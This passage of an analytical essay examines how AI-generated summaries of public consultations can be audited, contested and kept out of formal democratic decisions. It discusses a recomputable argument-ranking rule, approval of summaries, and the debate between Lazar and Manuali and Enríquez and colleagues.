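- A link to decisions: it is clear how the input bears on what the government does.

Mahajan has built open-source software that would help people trace and contest summaries. It produces a certificate for each summary and a page where participants can check whether the summary represents their submission. He notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't currently require such audits.

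As Noveck states them, the five standards don't cover the choice of question. A city that asked only about *p* and *q* could still meet all five by quoting everyone faithfully, reporting both sides, linking every sentence to its sources, answering complaints and explaining how the findings led to a road charge. To disclose its choices, it would also need to publish who chose the propositions, which ones they dropped, the prompts and model version, and the rule for handling conflicting majorities.

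### A rule that anyone can recompute

For binding votes, Syed and colleagues want more than disclosure. In their view, the method that decides which arguments voters see should meet seven criteria, each with its own test:

- Determinism: the same evidence and settings always give the same list.
- Evidence locality: an argument's score depends only on that argument and a small, specified set of others.
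- Author blindness: swapping the authors' names changes nothing.
- Semantic abstinence: the method doesn't read the arguments, so replacing each text with a code changes nothing.
- Reproducibility: an auditor can reconstruct any past list from the records.
- Contestability: every score breaks down into parts that people can check against public records.
- Configurability: voters, not the operator, choose the settings for their own lists.

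Their own rule is simple enough to check by hand. An argument gets one point for each endorsement. At the settings in their example, it also gets half a point for each endorsement of any argument it rebuts or reinforces. In that example, 31 people endorse the argument that night buses reduce drink-driving crashes. Its author has marked it as a rebuttal of a complaint about depot noise, which nine people endorse, so its score is 31 + 0.5 × 9 = 35.5.

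The simulations support publishing a rule more than they support using this one. When all the simulated authors gave genuine reasons, the rule covered no more of the available reasons than a random selection. It did slightly better than random when many submissions gave no valid reason, but worse in one test with a coordinated flood of arguments (0.71 against 0.74). The paper's detailed results also show more damage from the largest flood than the figures quoted earlier from its abstract. With a quarter of voters in the coalition, coverage fell to about 0.22, or 0.37 with the adjustment for authors. The team hasn't tested the rule on real voters or checked whether it disadvantages minorities, whose arguments tend to collect fewer endorsements.

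A language model that writes summaries can't meet the fourth criterion, since it has to read the text. But Syed and colleagues would let a model label the reasons in an argument when its author submits it, because the author can see the label and correct it. A city could similarly have a model suggest a reading of each comment, such as "accepts *p*, rejects *q*", let the resident confirm or change it, and count the results by a published rule. The resident who would pay the charge if the night buses ran could then reject the label "supports the charge". She still couldn't express a view that the city had no label for.

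### Can approval cure a biased agenda?

Some tools let participants correct the summary itself. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that transcribes small-group conversations and analyses them while people are still in the room, so they can challenge and refine the analysis. This should catch many misreadings, though the blog points out that a more accurate analysis doesn't make the group more representative. A right to correct also does little if people don't use it. Syed and colleagues would therefore show voters the reasons for a ranking automatically, without waiting for them to ask.

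Approval is a weaker safeguard against a biased choice of propositions. Suppose the city asks residents to approve its report sentence by sentence. "Congestion is serious" passes with 66%, "A charge would reduce it" passes with 64%, and nobody votes on whether to introduce one. If someone adds "The city should not introduce the charge", it passes with 70%, and the residents have approved a contradiction. Approving several linked sentences is a form of judgment aggregation, so the theorems apply here too.

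A single vote on the whole report avoids this problem, but residents might approve a report they don't fully agree with. Only 30% agree with both of the first two sentences, yet others might approve the report as a fair account of what their neighbours think. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that approval after the fact shows much, because people who approve one slate of statements might have preferred another they never saw.

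To repair the agenda, participants would need, at a minimum, to be able to add a missing proposition and have everyone vote on it before the report is final. In the constructed city, one resident who added *r* would expose the problem, but the city would still have to decide which of the three majority judgments to give up.

Making people feel heard does not replace the power to repeal or reform a decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), an interview with an AI and a display of other people's views both made participants feel more heard. But the process gave them no way to do either, and some doubted that anyone would look at the avatars representing them.

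### Formal and informal uses

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that people need procedures that are fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, because they disagree deeply and have unequal power. A model that aggregates opinions would replace such a procedure with something nobody can properly inspect, and making the model more accurate wouldn't answer this objection.

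Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* raises the related concern that an AI system has to optimize for something, such as consensus, while democracy keeps conflicts between values open and lets the losing side try again. This concern applies more to a system that produces a final text than to one that helps people argue.

Enríquez and colleagues argue for using models to help people deliberate at scale. They cite an experiment in which a model suggested more considerate wording to people arguing about politics. The conversations improved, and participants' policy views didn't shift. In another study, accurate charts of public opinion increased agreement across party lines. They acknowledge that such results show these methods can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they already work reliably everywhere.

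The two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Enríquez and colleagues explicitly adopt Lazar and Manuali's position that models should stay "at arm's length" from formal decisions. Both teams see a role for models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organize and hold leaders to account. Enríquez and colleagues also want people to check model-generated text, and prefer several options to a single recommendation.

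They also distinguish software that finds agreement among statements people wrote from software that generates consensus statements, and say the second kind risks replacing deliberation. The constructed city shows a limit to this distinction. Software could find all three majority views in the residents' own words, but whoever chose which two to report would still decide what the report implied about the charge.

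Public consultations are hard to classify as formal or informal uses. They are usually advisory, but a council may rely on the summary as its only account of what residents think. If councillors can read the comments, order a different analysis and explain their decision in their own words, the summary is closer to the informal uses that both papers accept. But if the council treats "residents support the charge" as settling the matter, the software's summary has in effect become part of a formal decision.
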